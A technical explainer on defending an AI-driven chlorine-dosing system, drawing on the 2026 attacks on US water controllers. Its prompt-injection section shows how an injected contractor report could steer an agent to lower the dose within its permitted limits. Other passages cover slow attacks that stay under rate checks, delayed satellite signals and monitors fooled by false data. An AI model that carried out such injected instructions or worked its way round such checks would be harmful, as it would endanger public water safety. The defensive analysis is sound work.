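The attacks on Minnesota's water systems involved a much simpler failure than a forged code. According to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026), the plant in Braham went offline, and Plymouth had trouble communicating with two water towers and several wastewater lift stations. Braham asked residents to use less water for a few hours. South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept their services running after the attack affected automated controls. According to Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as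 Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026), Minnesota's IT agency cautioned that it counted a system as "impacted" once investigators had confirmed malicious activity, whether or not anyone lost water.

The Czech trade magazine Computertrends reports a talk in which the cybersecurity entrepreneur Erik Vaughan blamed mobile modems with default passwords and a lack of network segmentation. He seems to be right about the modems but probably wrong about the passwords.

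The best evidence is the FBI and EPA's July 30 notice, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), which covers incidents in at least seven states. The notice doesn't name Minnesota, but Shea (2026), in *Minnesota water systems hit in cyberattacks said to reach seven states*, links the attacks there to it. The attackers reached Rockwell MicroLogix 1100 and 1400 controllers over the internet. In a separate July 30 alert, CISA (2026) warned that operators, vendors or integrators had installed cellular modems that might not appear in a utility's records. According to Paganini's *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (2026), CISA's August guidance adds that many of the controllers had no firewall or gateway between them and the internet, which is a more basic fault than poor segmentation inside a plant.

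The FBI and EPA describe the attackers as "turning on and setting passwords", which suggests that some controllers had no active password and so no default to guess. CISA advises utilities to enable password protection and change default passwords, but it does not identify default passwords as the cause. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) includes "default or weak credentials" in its description of the pattern but does not attribute the phrase to investigators. TechRadar's *'We need to stop confusing compliance with security'* reports that attackers exploited default or missing passwords in an earlier campaign, compromising at least 75 Unitronics controllers between November 2023 and January 2024. Later accounts may have merged the two campaigns. Minnesota has said only that the intrusions shared methods of access, and it is withholding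 the details, so even the modem explanation remains an inference for that state.

An unused password feature was worse than none, because the attackers could use it to lock the operators out. Utilities reported loss of pressure and flooding to the FBI, which is hard to reconcile with CISA's view, reported by SecureWorld, that the wave of attacks caused no significant disruption. A drop in pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

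Authenticating sensor messages would not have stopped this attack, because the attackers could connect to the controller itself. The FBI and EPA recommend not exposing PLCs directly to the internet, setting strong passwords and turning each controller's key switch to "run", which blocks changes to its program. An attacker would then have to reach the cabinet to turn the switch back. The agencies also advise checking the program first, because the switch would lock in any existing alterations, and at least one organisation had found altered program files at several sites. TechRadar reports that 791 MicroLogix 1400 controllers were still reachable online on November 17.

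### Identities for machines

The works also has to verify which program is at the other end of a connection. The dosing model involves three programs. The inference service runs the model and sends doses to the PLC, the training pipeline produces new versions of the model, and a monitoring agent watches the doses and raises alarms.

Each should have its own certificate, a small file that ties a name to a public key and carries the signature of an authority that the works trusts. When the inference service connects to the PLC, or to a gateway in front of it, the two authenticate each other:

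1. Each side sends its certificate.
2. Each side checks the other's certificate for a valid signature, an unexpired date and the expected name.
3. Each side signs fresh data from this connection with its private key, which proves that it holds the key and has not merely copied the certificate.
4. The two sides agree on temporary keys, which protect the doses that follow.

Checking both sides matters because either could be an impostor. A false inference service could send a dangerous dose, and a false PLC could receive the real dose commands while the pump followed others. The private key is safest in a security chip that never releases it. An intruder on the server can still use the chip to sign messages, but only until the works removes the intruder, whereas a copied key stays usable until the works revokes the certificate.

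Sharing one identity among the three programs saves an hour at installation but makes an incident much harder to contain. If the monitoring agent uses the same key as the inference service, anyone who breaks into the agent can send doses. Revoking the shared certificate would stop both dosing and monitoring. With separate identities, staff can cut off the agent alone and give each program only the permissions it needs.

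The logs should also identify the AI separately from human operators. If the inference service logs in with the night operator's account and raises the dose to 2.4 mg/L, the log will show that the operator set it, and investigators may spend hours questioning the wrong person. A useful record would name the inference service, the model version and the person who approved the dose, if anyone did.

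NIST's draft overlay lists session authenticity, component authenticity and event logging among the controls it may add. NIST assumes that an AI system's access control may be part of the organisation-wide identity system. This is convenient in an office but riskier at a plant. If the PLC's gateway depends on the company's central directory, an attacker who takes over the directory can create a valid identity for any machine, and a directory outage could interrupt dosing. A small certificate authority inside the plant avoids both problems but adds another system to maintain. Certificates also expire, and if the plant forgets to renew one, its PLC may reject valid doses.

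### A genuine camera and an altered sign

A message authentication code (MAC) cannot detect tampering with what a sensor measures, such as the water around a chlorine probe. If someone puts stickers on a stop sign, a car's camera sends an accurate picture of the altered sign with a valid MAC, and the trained model may misread the sign.

Eykholt and colleagues showed in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018) that altering a physical object can fool an image classifier. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. The classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen in 84.8% of the video frames. But they had trained the classifier themselves, and it judged each frame separately.

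In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested published attacks against the sign-recognition systems of cars already on sale. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions, but most did not transfer from one system to another, and the overall success rate was much lower than academic results had suggested.

One likely reason is what the researchers call spatial memorisation. Once a commercial system has recognised a sign, it tends to remember it until the car has passed the sign's position, even if the sign doesn't appear in later frames. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore fool the system over the whole approach.

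Suppose the stickers hide the sign in 95% of frames, the car takes 40 frames on its approach, and the system needs only one correct frame to remember the sign. If the frames were independent, the sign would stay hidden with a probability of 0.95^40, or about 13%. An academic test that counted frames would put the same attack's success rate at 95%. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so the true probability would probably be higher than 13%.

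A system that remembers the signs it detects is easier to fool with a fake sign. Under the same assumptions, if a fake fooled the model in only 5% of frames, the system would have an 87% chance of detecting it at least once and remembering it. A sensible designer would require several matching frames before the system accepts a sign, which would make it harder for an attacker to plant a fake but easier to hide a real sign.

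A low overall success rate for attacks is a weak defence, because an attacker can buy the same model of car and look for an attack that works on it.

### A genuine satellite signal that arrives late

Satellite navigation has the same gap, despite much stronger cryptography. A satellite cannot share a secret MAC key with the millions of receivers it broadcasts to, because any receiver's owner could then forge the satellite's messages. Galileo, the European system, solves this by publishing each key after use. This service, called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), became operational in July 2025.

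The satellite first sends its navigation data, including its orbit and clock corrections. In the next 30-second block, it sends a short code computed from those data with a key that nobody else knows yet. It releases the key in the block after that, and the receiver can then check the code. A forger who learns the key then is too late, provided the receiver's clock is accurate enough to tell that the key is already public. The receiver checks the key itself by hashing it repeatedly until it reaches an earlier key that Galileo has signed.

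OSNMA therefore stops an attacker from forging a satellite's orbital data. However, a receiver calculates its position from when each signal arrives, and the authentication code covers only the content of the message. If an attacker records the genuine signals and rebroadcasts them slightly later at higher power, every code will still be correct. A delay of one microsecond adds about 300 metres to the apparent distance from a satellite.

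Delaying all the signals equally mostly shifts the receiver's clock. This matters to power grids, many of which use satellite time to compare the phase of the voltage at distant substations. The usual standard allows a measurement error of 1%, which at 60 hertz corresponds to a timing error of about 26 microseconds. The problem is the same as with the delayed flow reading, but on a much shorter timescale. A delay of 50 microseconds would exceed the limit, yet it is 600,000 times shorter than the 30 seconds between OSNMA's code and its key.

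### Comparing sensors based on different physics

A partial safeguard is to measure the same thing in a second way that the same attack cannot influence. A substation can compare satellite time with an on-site atomic clock. A car can check its satellite position against its wheel speed and inertial sensors, and a speed-limit sign against a stored map.

Suppose someone alters the water around the chlorine probe at the works so that it reads low, and the model responds by doubling the dose. The reading and the dose are both authentic, but a scale under the tank that supplies the pump can still reveal the excess, because it weighs the chlorine solution and doesn't rely on the probe. At 120 grams of chlorine per litre, the normal dose uses 5 litres an hour and the doubled dose uses 10, so a scale that can detect a difference of one litre would show the excess after about 12 minutes.

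A second instrument in the same sampling cell would not help, even if it used a different chemical principle, because it would measure the same altered water. Two good sensors would not help either if their readings passed through one compromised gateway. A different measurement principle is useful only if the instruments also have separate locations, wiring and keys.

Disagreement between sensors also doesn't show which one is wrong. After a storm, dirty water may really need twice as much chlorine, and the scale would show the same rise. With three independent measurements, the works could trust the two that agree, but many small utilities would struggle to pay for and calibrate a third.

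Combining sensors can hide an attack if the system blends their readings instead of comparing them. *Drift with Devil* (Shen et al., 2020) tested this using recorded drives and the positioning software of a self-driving system that combined satellite, lidar (laser ranging) and inertial data. At times, the software assigned low confidence to its other sensors and relied heavily on the satellite position. By waiting for those moments, the simulated attack pushed the estimated position far enough to take a car off the road in at least 97% of attempts, without having to fool the lidar. The rate on real roads may be lower, because these were simulations on six recordings.

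A system that compares the sensors' readings before combining them could have raised an alarm when they diverged. It would still have to tolerate some disagreement, since wheels slip, clocks drift and chlorine probes foul, and an adaptive attacker can keep the false reading within that tolerance. The tolerance, which has to be chosen statistically, determines how much harm an attacker can do unnoticed.

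## Authorisation of what the component may read, change and command

Authentication lets the PLC at the fictional waterworks verify that a dose came from the dosing model's inference service, and authorisation determines what that service may do. The usual rule is least privilege, under which every person and program gets only the permissions its job requires.

### Least privilege for people, pipelines and the model

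The engineer who retrains the model chooses its training records and settings, so they can change future doses without touching the pump. A second person should test and approve each new version. A plant with five staff may need its supplier or a neighbouring utility to do this.

The same approval should cover configuration files, such as the one that sets how the server rescales sensor readings, because NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour.

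NIST suggests limiting the training pipeline's service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. The pipeline could read a copy of the historian's data and write a candidate model to a test folder. A separate release program would install the candidate after approval, so an attacker who took over the training machine could poison a candidate but not install it. NIST also expects permissions to change over a model's life. Because the works retrains only twice a year, it can disable the pipeline's account between runs.

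The inference service needs to read four tags (named data points in a control system) and write one.

| Party | May read | May change or command |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who retrains the model | Copy of the historian's data, training code | Training settings and candidate models |
| Person who approves releases | Candidate models and test results | Approval or rejection of a candidate |
| Training pipeline | Copy of the historian's data | Files in the test folder |
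| Release program | Approved candidates | The model file on the server |
| Inference service | Flow, turbidity, temperature and residual chlorine | One proposed dose |
| Operator | All readings and proposals | The dose, and the switch that stops automatic dosing |

The inference service writes only a proposed pump speed, which the PLC's program checks before applying it. The service has no permission to set the speed itself, edit the PLC's program, silence an alarm or delete a log entry. In the attacks on American utilities, intruders changed PLC logic and disabled alarms, but someone who took over the inference service could do neither with its permissions.

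Older equipment often cannot enforce a list of permitted commands. Ordinary Modbus has no user accounts, so a program that can write one value in a PLC can usually write all the others the protocol exposes. A gateway in front of the PLC can enforce the list instead by dropping any command that is not on it.

Suppliers can also add permissions that nobody at the works intended to grant. CISA reports that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection. It advises operators to have the contract state when they can disable these features. Without that clause, a routine update could add a second model able to influence the pump.

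### Checking the type, range and rate of each command

A component that is allowed to write only one value can still set that value to a dangerous level. The works therefore needs an enforcement point, a small program that checks every proposal before the pump acts on it. It should run in the PLC or the gateway, because an attacker who controlled the model's server could skip any check that ran there.

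Suppose the works permits doses from 0.8 to 2.0 mg/L and a maximum change of 0.1 mg/L in ten minutes. The enforcement point makes three checks:

1. **Type:** the proposal must be a single ordinary number. Computers have a special value, "not a number", for failed calculations, and every greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. A rule that rejects values below 0.8 or above 2.0 would let it through, whereas a rule that accepts only values between them would not.
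2. **Range:** the number must lie between 0.8 and 2.0.
3. **Rate:** the number must be within 0.1 of every dose that the PLC has applied in the past ten minutes. If the program compared it only with the previous proposal, an attacker could add 0.1 every minute and reach 2.0 in eight minutes.

If a proposal fails, the PLC keeps the last accepted dose for a limited time and raises an alarm. Reducing a proposal of 5.0 to 2.0 without an alarm would be worse, because it would hide the attack and still give the attacker the highest permitted dose.

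An attacker who fully controls the component and starts from 1.2 mg/L can steadily raise the dose by at most 0.01 mg/L a minute. At that rate, the dose reaches the upper limit of 2.0 mg/L after 80 minutes. If the attacker lowers the dose instead, it falls to 0.8 mg/L after 40 minutes. Without these limits, the gradual attack described earlier took the dose to 2.4 mg/L in 24 minutes.

The low dose is the more serious problem. US rules allow up to 4 mg/L of chlorine in drinking water as an annual average, so a dose of 2.0 mg/L would mainly raise costs, create more chemical by-products and cause complaints about taste. But if 0.7 mg/L of the chlorine normally reacts with impurities, a dose of 1.2 mg/L leaves 0.5 mg/L to protect the water in the pipes, while a dose of 0.8 mg/L leaves only 0.1 mg/L. US rules generally require at least 0.2 mg/L in treated surface water when it enters the distribution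 system. The attacker could hold the dose at 0.8 mg/L for days without breaking either limit.

A limit on the dose also fails if the flow reading is false. With the doubled flow reading described earlier, a permitted proposal of 2.0 mg/L sets the pump to 33 grams a minute, and the water receives 4.0 mg/L. A second limit on the pump itself, at about 17 grams a minute, would prevent this. The works would have to raise that limit if the true flow increased.

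Tighter limits also restrict a model that is working properly. If a storm brings in dirtier water, 1.3 mg/L of chlorine might react instead of 0.7 mg/L. The right dose would rise to 1.8 mg/L, but the model would need an hour to reach it, and for the first half-hour the water would leave the works with less than 0.2 mg/L of chlorine. The works could allow the dose to rise faster than it falls, since a temporary overdose within the permitted range does less harm. If the dose could rise by up to 0.3 mg/L every ten minutes, chlorine would stay below 0.2 mg/L for only ten minutes, but a compromised component could raise the dose to 2.0 mg/L in 27 minutes.

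### Approval by a human operator

A person can judge circumstances that a fixed limit leaves out, such as a storm. CISA advises keeping a human in the loop in general. Where AI actively updates control logic, it also suggests creating points for a person to intervene, using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the system's state. It also recommends training staff to check AI outputs by other means, including their own senses.

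Even at ten seconds each, reviewing all 1,440 daily proposals would take four hours. Suppose one in 10,000 is harmful, or about one a week, and the operator rejects 95% of harmful proposals and 1% of good ones. She would reject about 105 good proposals for every harmful one she caught. After months in which her doubts were nearly always mistaken, she would have good reason to stop acting on them. CISA recommends comparing an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true ones, and the same comparison is useful for the operator who approves its outputs.

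A careful attacker would also make each proposal look reasonable. A rise from 1.20 to 1.21 mg/L looks like ordinary variation, but the operator could approve 60 such rises in an hour and end up at 1.8 mg/L. CISA recommends that operators request explanations with AI outputs, but considers it an open question whether explainability tools are adequate for industrial systems. An explanation could also be coherent even if it was computed from a false reading.

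It would be better to ask for approval less often and about larger changes. The operator could set a dose of 1.2 and let the component adjust it between 1.1 and 1.3 by itself. Any dose outside that band would need approval, and the approval screen would show the trend over the past day and a reading from an independent chlorine probe. If each approval moved the band by 0.1, an attacker would need seven approvals to reach 2.0, and the operator would have a much better chance of noticing the climb.

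The approval must also apply to a specific value. If the operator clicks "yes" and the server then sends the dose, a compromised server can display 1.4 and send 1.9. The operator's workstation should send the approved value directly to the PLC, with a time limit so that an approval given during a storm expires before the next morning.

### Language-model agents with valid permissions

An AI agent is software that can process data, make decisions and start actions by itself. Many agents use a large language model, which can't reliably separate the text it should act on from the text it should only process. The dosing model doesn't have this problem because it reads four numbers, but an agent may read maintenance reports, emails and manuals. An attacker can therefore place instructions in something the agent will read, which is called prompt injection. CISA lists it among the security risks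 specific to AI.

Suppose the works gives an agent permission to read contractors' reports and adjust the dose. A contractor submits a report containing a sentence that leads the agent to lower the dose to 0.8 mg/L. The agent sends the command under its own identity with a valid certificate. It has permission to change the dose, and 0.8 mg/L is within the permitted range. If it lowers the dose slowly enough, every check passes, and the contractor has in effect used the agent's permissions to control a pump without being authorised to do so.

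The works should restrict what the agent can do according to the least trusted text it reads. An agent that reads outside reports could draft work orders for a person to review, but it should not have permission to write to the PLC. A stricter permission check on the agent's identity would not help, because the identity is genuine. Filters that look for suspicious instructions may stop some attacks, but an attacker can reword the text until it gets through.

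CISA advises against letting large language models make safety decisions because they can invent plausible answers. Prompt injection would be a reason not to even if the models never invented anything. CISA also notes that engineers usually build randomness into these models, so a model that gave the correct command in testing may give a different one in service.

Chlorine dosing seems to fall within this advice, since CISA uses "safety" to mean physical safety and gives systems that deliver chemical agents as an example. An AI agent in the business network could still summarise a month of exported chlorine readings without permission to control the pump.

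### Authorised actions that are wrong

The steered agent is one case of a more general problem, which *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes for mobile phone networks. In O-RAN, an open design for these networks, third-party applications can adjust radio equipment in a control loop of 10 milliseconds to one second. The industry's security rules cover the identity of these applications, their permissions and the integrity of their models.

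Al-Eryani argues that authorisation rules cannot establish whether an action is right. An application's permission to shift load between cells is fixed, for example, but whether it should do so depends on the situation, which changes from moment to moment. A compromised application with valid permissions can therefore keep issuing harmful commands, and a model can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it.

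For example, a chlorine dose of 1.2 mg/L at the waterworks is correct on a dry day but leaves no chlorine in the pipes when the storm brings dirtier water, even though the component, its permissions and its command have not changed. A compromised component could therefore do serious harm just by repeating the previous day's dose.

As with the altered stop sign, an attacker may not need to forge any data. In Al-Eryani's example, phones deliberately create a poor radio condition and then report it truthfully, so the controller responds to a condition that the attacker chose. (The paper's main mathematical result concerns when a safety monitor can still recognise danger if some of its measurements are false.)

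Part of Al-Eryani's evidence for a gap in the industry's rules is weak, though the argument doesn't depend on it. Al-Eryani notes that the terms "fallback", "control loop" and "measurement" are missing from the O-RAN security group's study of zero trust, an approach that grants no access automatically. Their absence from one document doesn't prove that engineers have neglected the problem, and the paper acknowledges that a separate O-RAN specification deals with conflicts between applications.

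Authorisation can also depend on current conditions. Attribute-based access control bases each decision on properties of the requester, the object, the operation and the environment. For instance, a water treatment works could permit doses above 1.5 mg/L only when turbidity is high. This would stop some harmful commands that a fixed range would allow. However, an engineer would have to anticipate the condition, and an attacker who could falsify the turbidity reading could obtain permission for the higher dose.

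Another option is to reduce an agent's permissions when its reports disagree with those of other agents. Al-Eryani tested a trust score of this kind with five simulated agents. When one agent was wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. When an attacker gave the agents misleading but consistent measurements, no score fell below 0.48, even as the network left its safe range. Each agent had drawn the correct conclusion from false data, so they agreed with one another.

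### A shield around learned access control

Some researchers also use trained models to make permission decisions. For example, a model might decide whether a contractor may log in at two in the morning when the written rules do not cover the case. Because the model can be wrong or compromised, designers put a deterministic shield after it. This short program refuses any request on its list of prohibitions, even if the model approved it, and otherwise passes on the model's decision.

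According to *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026), this design prevents even a completely hostile model from granting a prohibited request, provided that the shield's code is correct, every request passes through the shield, and the shield has accurate information about each request. The shield has no effect on requests that are not on the prohibited list. The range check at the works is a small shield of this kind, which blocks 5.0 mg/L with certainty but has no effect on 0.8 mg/L.

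Their experiments show that a shield can miss most of the requests a model wrongly grants. They trained a model on a document-sharing policy, deliberately making 15% of its training labels wrong. The model granted 41% of the test requests that the shield's checked list prohibited, and the shield blocked all of them. But the list covered only 4.2% of possible requests, so 28% of all the requests that the policy should have refused were still granted, down from 30% without the shield.

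A longer list of prohibitions is hard to write without blocking actions that the policy allows. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati used five public access policies, each with a description in ordinary English and a set of formal rules. One of them turned the English restrictions into prohibitions, and they checked each prohibition against every possible request, up to 794,250 for one policy. Of 23 prohibitions that faithfully restated an explicit restriction, 16 blocked something that the policy allowed. Three language models that had not seen the formal rules did the same task, and between 50% and 66% of their prohibitions also blocked something allowed.

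The main cause was that a sentence containing "only" usually applied to one part of a policy, while rules elsewhere made exceptions. One policy has a rule that only the sales department can view invoices and another that lets auditors read them. A waterworks could easily make the same mistake. Its dosing manual might allow only the duty operator to change the dose, while its emergency plan lets the shift supervisor stop chlorination. A shield built from the manual alone would block the supervisor in an emergency.

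For the two policies that contained explicit restrictions, the unchecked lists would have blocked between 16% and 78% of what the policies allowed. Twelve of the language models' 113 prohibitions matched no possible request, so they would have blocked nothing. At the works, this could happen if a rule used a tag name that no longer existed in the PLC.

Both faults are easy to find if the plant has a formal list of what it allows. With 12 identities, 200 tags and two operations (reading and writing), there are only 4,800 possible requests, which a laptop can test in well under a second. A plant whose rules exist only in manuals would have to write the formal list first, because it has nothing to test the prohibitions against. The results come from only two policies with explicit restrictions, and professional policy writers might do better than the author and the language models did.

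The shield also depends on attributes, the facts it uses to recognise a prohibited request, such as a person's role or a device's location. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati assume that a trusted store attests the origin and accuracy of the important ones. They tested what happens when this assumption fails, using an artificial policy they wrote. When attributes were missing, the shield failed to recognise about 60% of prohibited requests. A model that always granted access then let all of those through, while an honest model granted only about 3% of prohibited requests. The exact figures are weak evidence about real plants, but they show why a missing attribute should not count as permission.

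Refusing every request with a missing attribute is sensible for a remote login but riskier for a dose command, because the pump would keep its old setting or stop while water continued to flow. The works would then need to alert an operator and perhaps switch to another controller.

The shield and the range check can act only on commands that pass through them. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati assume that every command passes through the shield. If a plant leaves its PLC exposed to the internet, as in the July 2026 attacks, an intruder could change the pump's setting without going through the enforcement point.

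## Network segmentation around the component

Segmentation divides a network into zones and restricts the traffic between them. At the fictional waterworks, it can force every command to pass through the range check. It also limits how far an intruder can get beyond the first machine they infect. On an undivided network, an attacker who infects a computer in the billing office can send messages straight to the PLC.

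### The dosing model's network

The works could divide its equipment into six IEC 62443 zones, with conduits between them:

- **Control zone:** the sensors, the PLC and its gateway, the pump and the operator's workstation.
- **Model zone:** the server that runs the inference service.
- **Operations zone:** the historian, the monitoring agent and the program that releases new models.
- **Training zone:** the machine that retrains the model.
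- **Buffer zone:** a copy of the historian, a staging server for incoming files, and a jump host, which is the only machine through which engineers can log in from outside.
- **Business network:** billing, email and reports.

The model server has its own network zone because an attacker who took it over could otherwise reach the operator's workstation and falsify the display that might reveal a wrong dose.

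The buffer zone, which engineers often call a demilitarised zone (DMZ), sits between OT and IT so that neither connects directly to the other. A manager who wants last month's chlorine readings gets them from the copy, so her computer never contacts the historian. An attacker who took over the copy could falsify her report but would still have to cross another boundary to reach the historian.

The works permits only these flows between zones:

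| From | To | What passes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLC | Inference service | Flow, turbidity, temperature and residual chlorine | Every minute |
| Inference service | PLC, through the gateway | One proposed dose | Every minute |
| PLC | Historian | Readings, proposals and applied doses | Every minute |
| Monitoring agent | Operator's workstation | Alarms | When something looks wrong |
| Historian | Copy in the buffer zone | New records | Every five minutes |
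| Copy in the buffer zone | Business network | Reports | On request |
| Historian | Retraining machine | Training records | Twice a year |
| Retraining machine | Release program | A candidate model | Twice a year |
| Release program | Model server | An approved model | Twice a year |
| Staging server | Machines in the OT zones | Checked software updates | In maintenance windows |
| Jump host | Machines that need repair | An engineer's session | In approved windows |

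The business network therefore has no route to the PLC, and the inference service can neither read the historian nor connect to the internet.

*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which CISA wrote with the FBI and the Departments of War, Energy and State, recommends designing each zone to keep running without outside networks. The works could test this by unplugging the business network for a day and checking that dosing continues.

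### Firewalls and data diodes

A firewall on each conduit enforces the table with an allowlist, permitting the listed connections and dropping all others. If the OT zones contain 12 machines, there are 132 possible connections from one machine to another, and the firewalls permit only a few of them.

An ordinary firewall filters traffic mainly by address and protocol. That is too coarse for Modbus, so the gateway in front of the PLC has to inspect each command. CISA treats this kind of control as part of microsegmentation, down to read and write permissions for single data points in a PLC.

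A new allowlist can also block traffic the plant needs. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, Justin Chin of Ping Identity, which sells identity software, suggested running gateways in monitoring-only mode at first, then gradually tightening the rules. But a month of monitoring would probably miss a twice-yearly model update. Engineers have to add rare flows by hand, including those they would need in an emergency.

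A firewall runs software, so a mistake in its rules or a flaw in its code can let through traffic it should block. A data diode is hardware that passes data in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light detector at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so no change of settings can reverse the flow.

Most network software expects replies, which a diode cannot carry. To send the historian's records to the buffer zone, the works would need a small computer on each side:

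1. The historian sends its new records to the computer on the OT side, which confirms that they have arrived.
2. That computer numbers each record and sends it through the diode twice, because the other side cannot ask for a lost record.
3. The computer in the buffer zone discards damaged and duplicate records and passes the rest to the copy.
4. If record 500 follows record 498, it reports a gap, and somebody has to phone the operator to have record 499 sent again.

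The historian cannot detect that the copy has stopped working. A diode that sends data out of OT does not keep that data secret, since anyone who takes over the copy can read it.

### On the controller, on a site server or in the cloud

The best network layout depends on where the model runs.

| Placement | New attack path | Latency | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the controller | Model updates go to the device that drives the pump | No network delay, but the model uses the controller's processor | The model keeps running |
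| On a site server | An attacker who takes over the server can propose doses | Usually a few milliseconds | The PLC holds the last dose, then switches to conventional control |
| In a vendor's cloud | The vendor's staff, computers and internet connection become routes to the pump | Often tens of milliseconds, and variable | The same, but the works may be unable to repair the link |

Running the model on the controller removes a conduit, but it puts the model and the check on its output in the same device. It can also delay the control program. If the PLC repeats its program every 20 milliseconds and the model needs 50, the pump logic will run late unless the model has its own processor.

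CISA's 2025 guidance on AI in OT warns that cloud systems can introduce transmission delays and new attack paths from the internet. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away takes at least 10 milliseconds. That would be too slow for a substation command with a 4-millisecond limit, but it makes no difference to a model that proposes a dose once a minute.

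A long delay could still be dangerous at the works, because a proposal that arrives half an hour late may be wrong for the water now passing the pump. The PLC should therefore reject any proposal more than about two minutes old. Holding the last dose is also risky if the link fails just before a storm, because dirtier water needs more chlorine. CISA wants every process that uses AI to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual operation.

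A shared cloud also concentrates risk. If one vendor controls water dosing for 200 towns, an intruder at the vendor could change the dose in all of them.

The site server seems the best place to run the closed-loop dosing model, because the works controls the whole conduit and a separate device still checks the model's output. A vendor's cloud is easier to justify for an advisory model that receives readings but cannot send commands.

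### Pushing data out of OT

In the same 2025 guidance, CISA prefers architectures that push data out of OT over those that give an AI system persistent access into it. Under this approach, a cloud model that predicts when the pump will need maintenance would receive data sent out of OT and would have no persistent access into it.

If the vendor's model fetches readings from the historian whenever it needs them, the firewall must accept connections from the vendor at all times. An attacker who takes over the vendor's system can use that access to send the historian other requests or look for a flaw in its software. If the historian instead sends its readings to the buffer zone and the vendor collects them there, the attacker gets a copy of the readings but no connection into OT.

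CISA also suggests sending only the features or summaries that the AI system needs. Hourly averages would be useless for dosing, but they may be enough to predict pump wear, and they would reveal less to a thief than a reading every minute.

Pushing data out of OT can still leave a way in, because most network connections carry data in both directions once they are open, whichever side opened them. A vendor's program inside OT could send readings and receive commands over the same outbound connection, and the firewall would record only an outgoing connection. For data that must reach business networks, CISA recommends one-way transfer and audited staging buffers. A firewall rule that permits outgoing connections would not enforce one-way transfer, but a data diode would.

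### The return path to the pump

One-way transfer suits the advisory version of the dosing model. The readings leave the control zone through a data diode, the model's proposal appears on a screen outside the zone, and the operator types a dose into the PLC. The closed-loop version needs a path back into the zone because the pump has to receive the dose.

CISA's preference for one-way transfer fits its advice to keep a human in the loop, but it offers little help to a plant that runs a closed-loop model anyway. That plant must restrict the return path as much as it can.

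The gateway should read one number from each of the server's messages, apply the type, range and rate checks, and write the number into a new message to the PLC. It should not forward the original message, so anything else in it, such as malformed data designed to crash the PLC, does not reach the PLC.

The permitted range contains 121 doses in steps of 0.01 mg/L, so each proposal takes about 7 bits to express. At one proposal a minute, the return path carries roughly 1.2 kilobytes a day. An attacker on the model server could not use a path this narrow to log in to the PLC or change its program.

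The works could even replace the network connection with an analogue wire. Industrial instruments commonly represent a value as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. If 4 milliamps stood for 0.8 mg/L and 20 for 2.0, the server would propose 1.2 mg/L with a current of about 9.3 milliamps. A broken wire would carry no current, which the PLC could recognise as a fault. The readings could reach the server through a data diode, so the server could send signals back only through the wire. But a current cannot carry an authentication code, so the works would have to protect the whole wire from tampering.

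### Model updates and retraining data

The works sends a new model to the server only twice a year, but this path has far more room for an attack than the dose path. A 2-megabyte model file contains as much data as the dose path carries in more than four years, and could easily contain a backdoor.

If a supplier retrains the model, the new file has to enter OT from outside. CISA's April 2026 guide describes a suitable pattern for security software updates, in which a staging server in the DMZ downloads the updates and pushes them to the machines inside, which never communicate with the vendor. The works could handle supplied models and the software libraries for its own training machine in the same way. It should open the conduit to the model server only during an update and check the file's signature before loading it.

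CISA considers removable media a significant attack route into isolated systems, so carrying the file in on a USB stick doesn't avoid the risk. CISA recommends verifying signatures, restricting who may use such media and auditing their use.

Retraining data usually travel in the opposite direction, so a supplier can receive them through a diode. CISA warns that a model may preserve process readings in statistical form for longer than they would otherwise exist, so a contract that requires the supplier to delete the readings should also cover the trained model. According to RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, isolating sensitive AI infrastructure also reduces its exposure to attacks that extract information about the training data or skew the model.

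Together, the two paths form a slow loop. False readings in the historian can reach the next model entirely through flows that the works permits, so the firewalls do not block them.

### Zero trust and old equipment

Traditional segmentation gives machines inside a zone some trust because of where they are. Zero-trust systems remove that trust and check each request by identity and context, because their designers assume that an attacker is already inside.

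CISA says copying the office version into a plant is "neither reasonable nor feasible". In its April guide, it keeps segmentation as a main defence but asks operators to treat it as a policy they continually check. It also advises separating IT and OT account directories. Intruders such as Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, can steal credentials from an office directory, and those credentials may also work in OT if it uses the same directory or passwords.

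The guide makes safety allowances that an office would rarely need. Operators must have emergency access, for example through a closely monitored account that they use only when normal login fails. CISA also prioritizes signing messages over encrypting them, partly because an expired certificate need not halt operations if messages remain readable. This works only if the receiver raises an alarm about the certificate but still accepts the message, and accepting it weakens the check.

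Much old equipment cannot support zero trust directly, so CISA suggests substitutes:

| Zero-trust measure | Difficulty with old equipment | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts and multifactor login | Many devices predate modern account systems | Login at a jump host |
| Authenticated messages | Older protocols do not support them | Gateways that send the messages through a secure tunnel |
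| Active scanning | A scan may knock a device offline | Passive monitoring of network traffic |
| Security software on each device | Too little computing power, a closed operating system or a restrictive warranty | Monitoring of processor use, memory and configuration |
| Prompt security patches | Patching may stop the process | Tighter limits on the device's connections |

Most of these substitutes sit outside the device they protect. One jump host can add a proper login to 20 old controllers, but an attacker who takes over the jump host may reach all 20. CISA therefore recommends patching remote-access systems and other devices at the network's edge more often than the equipment behind them.

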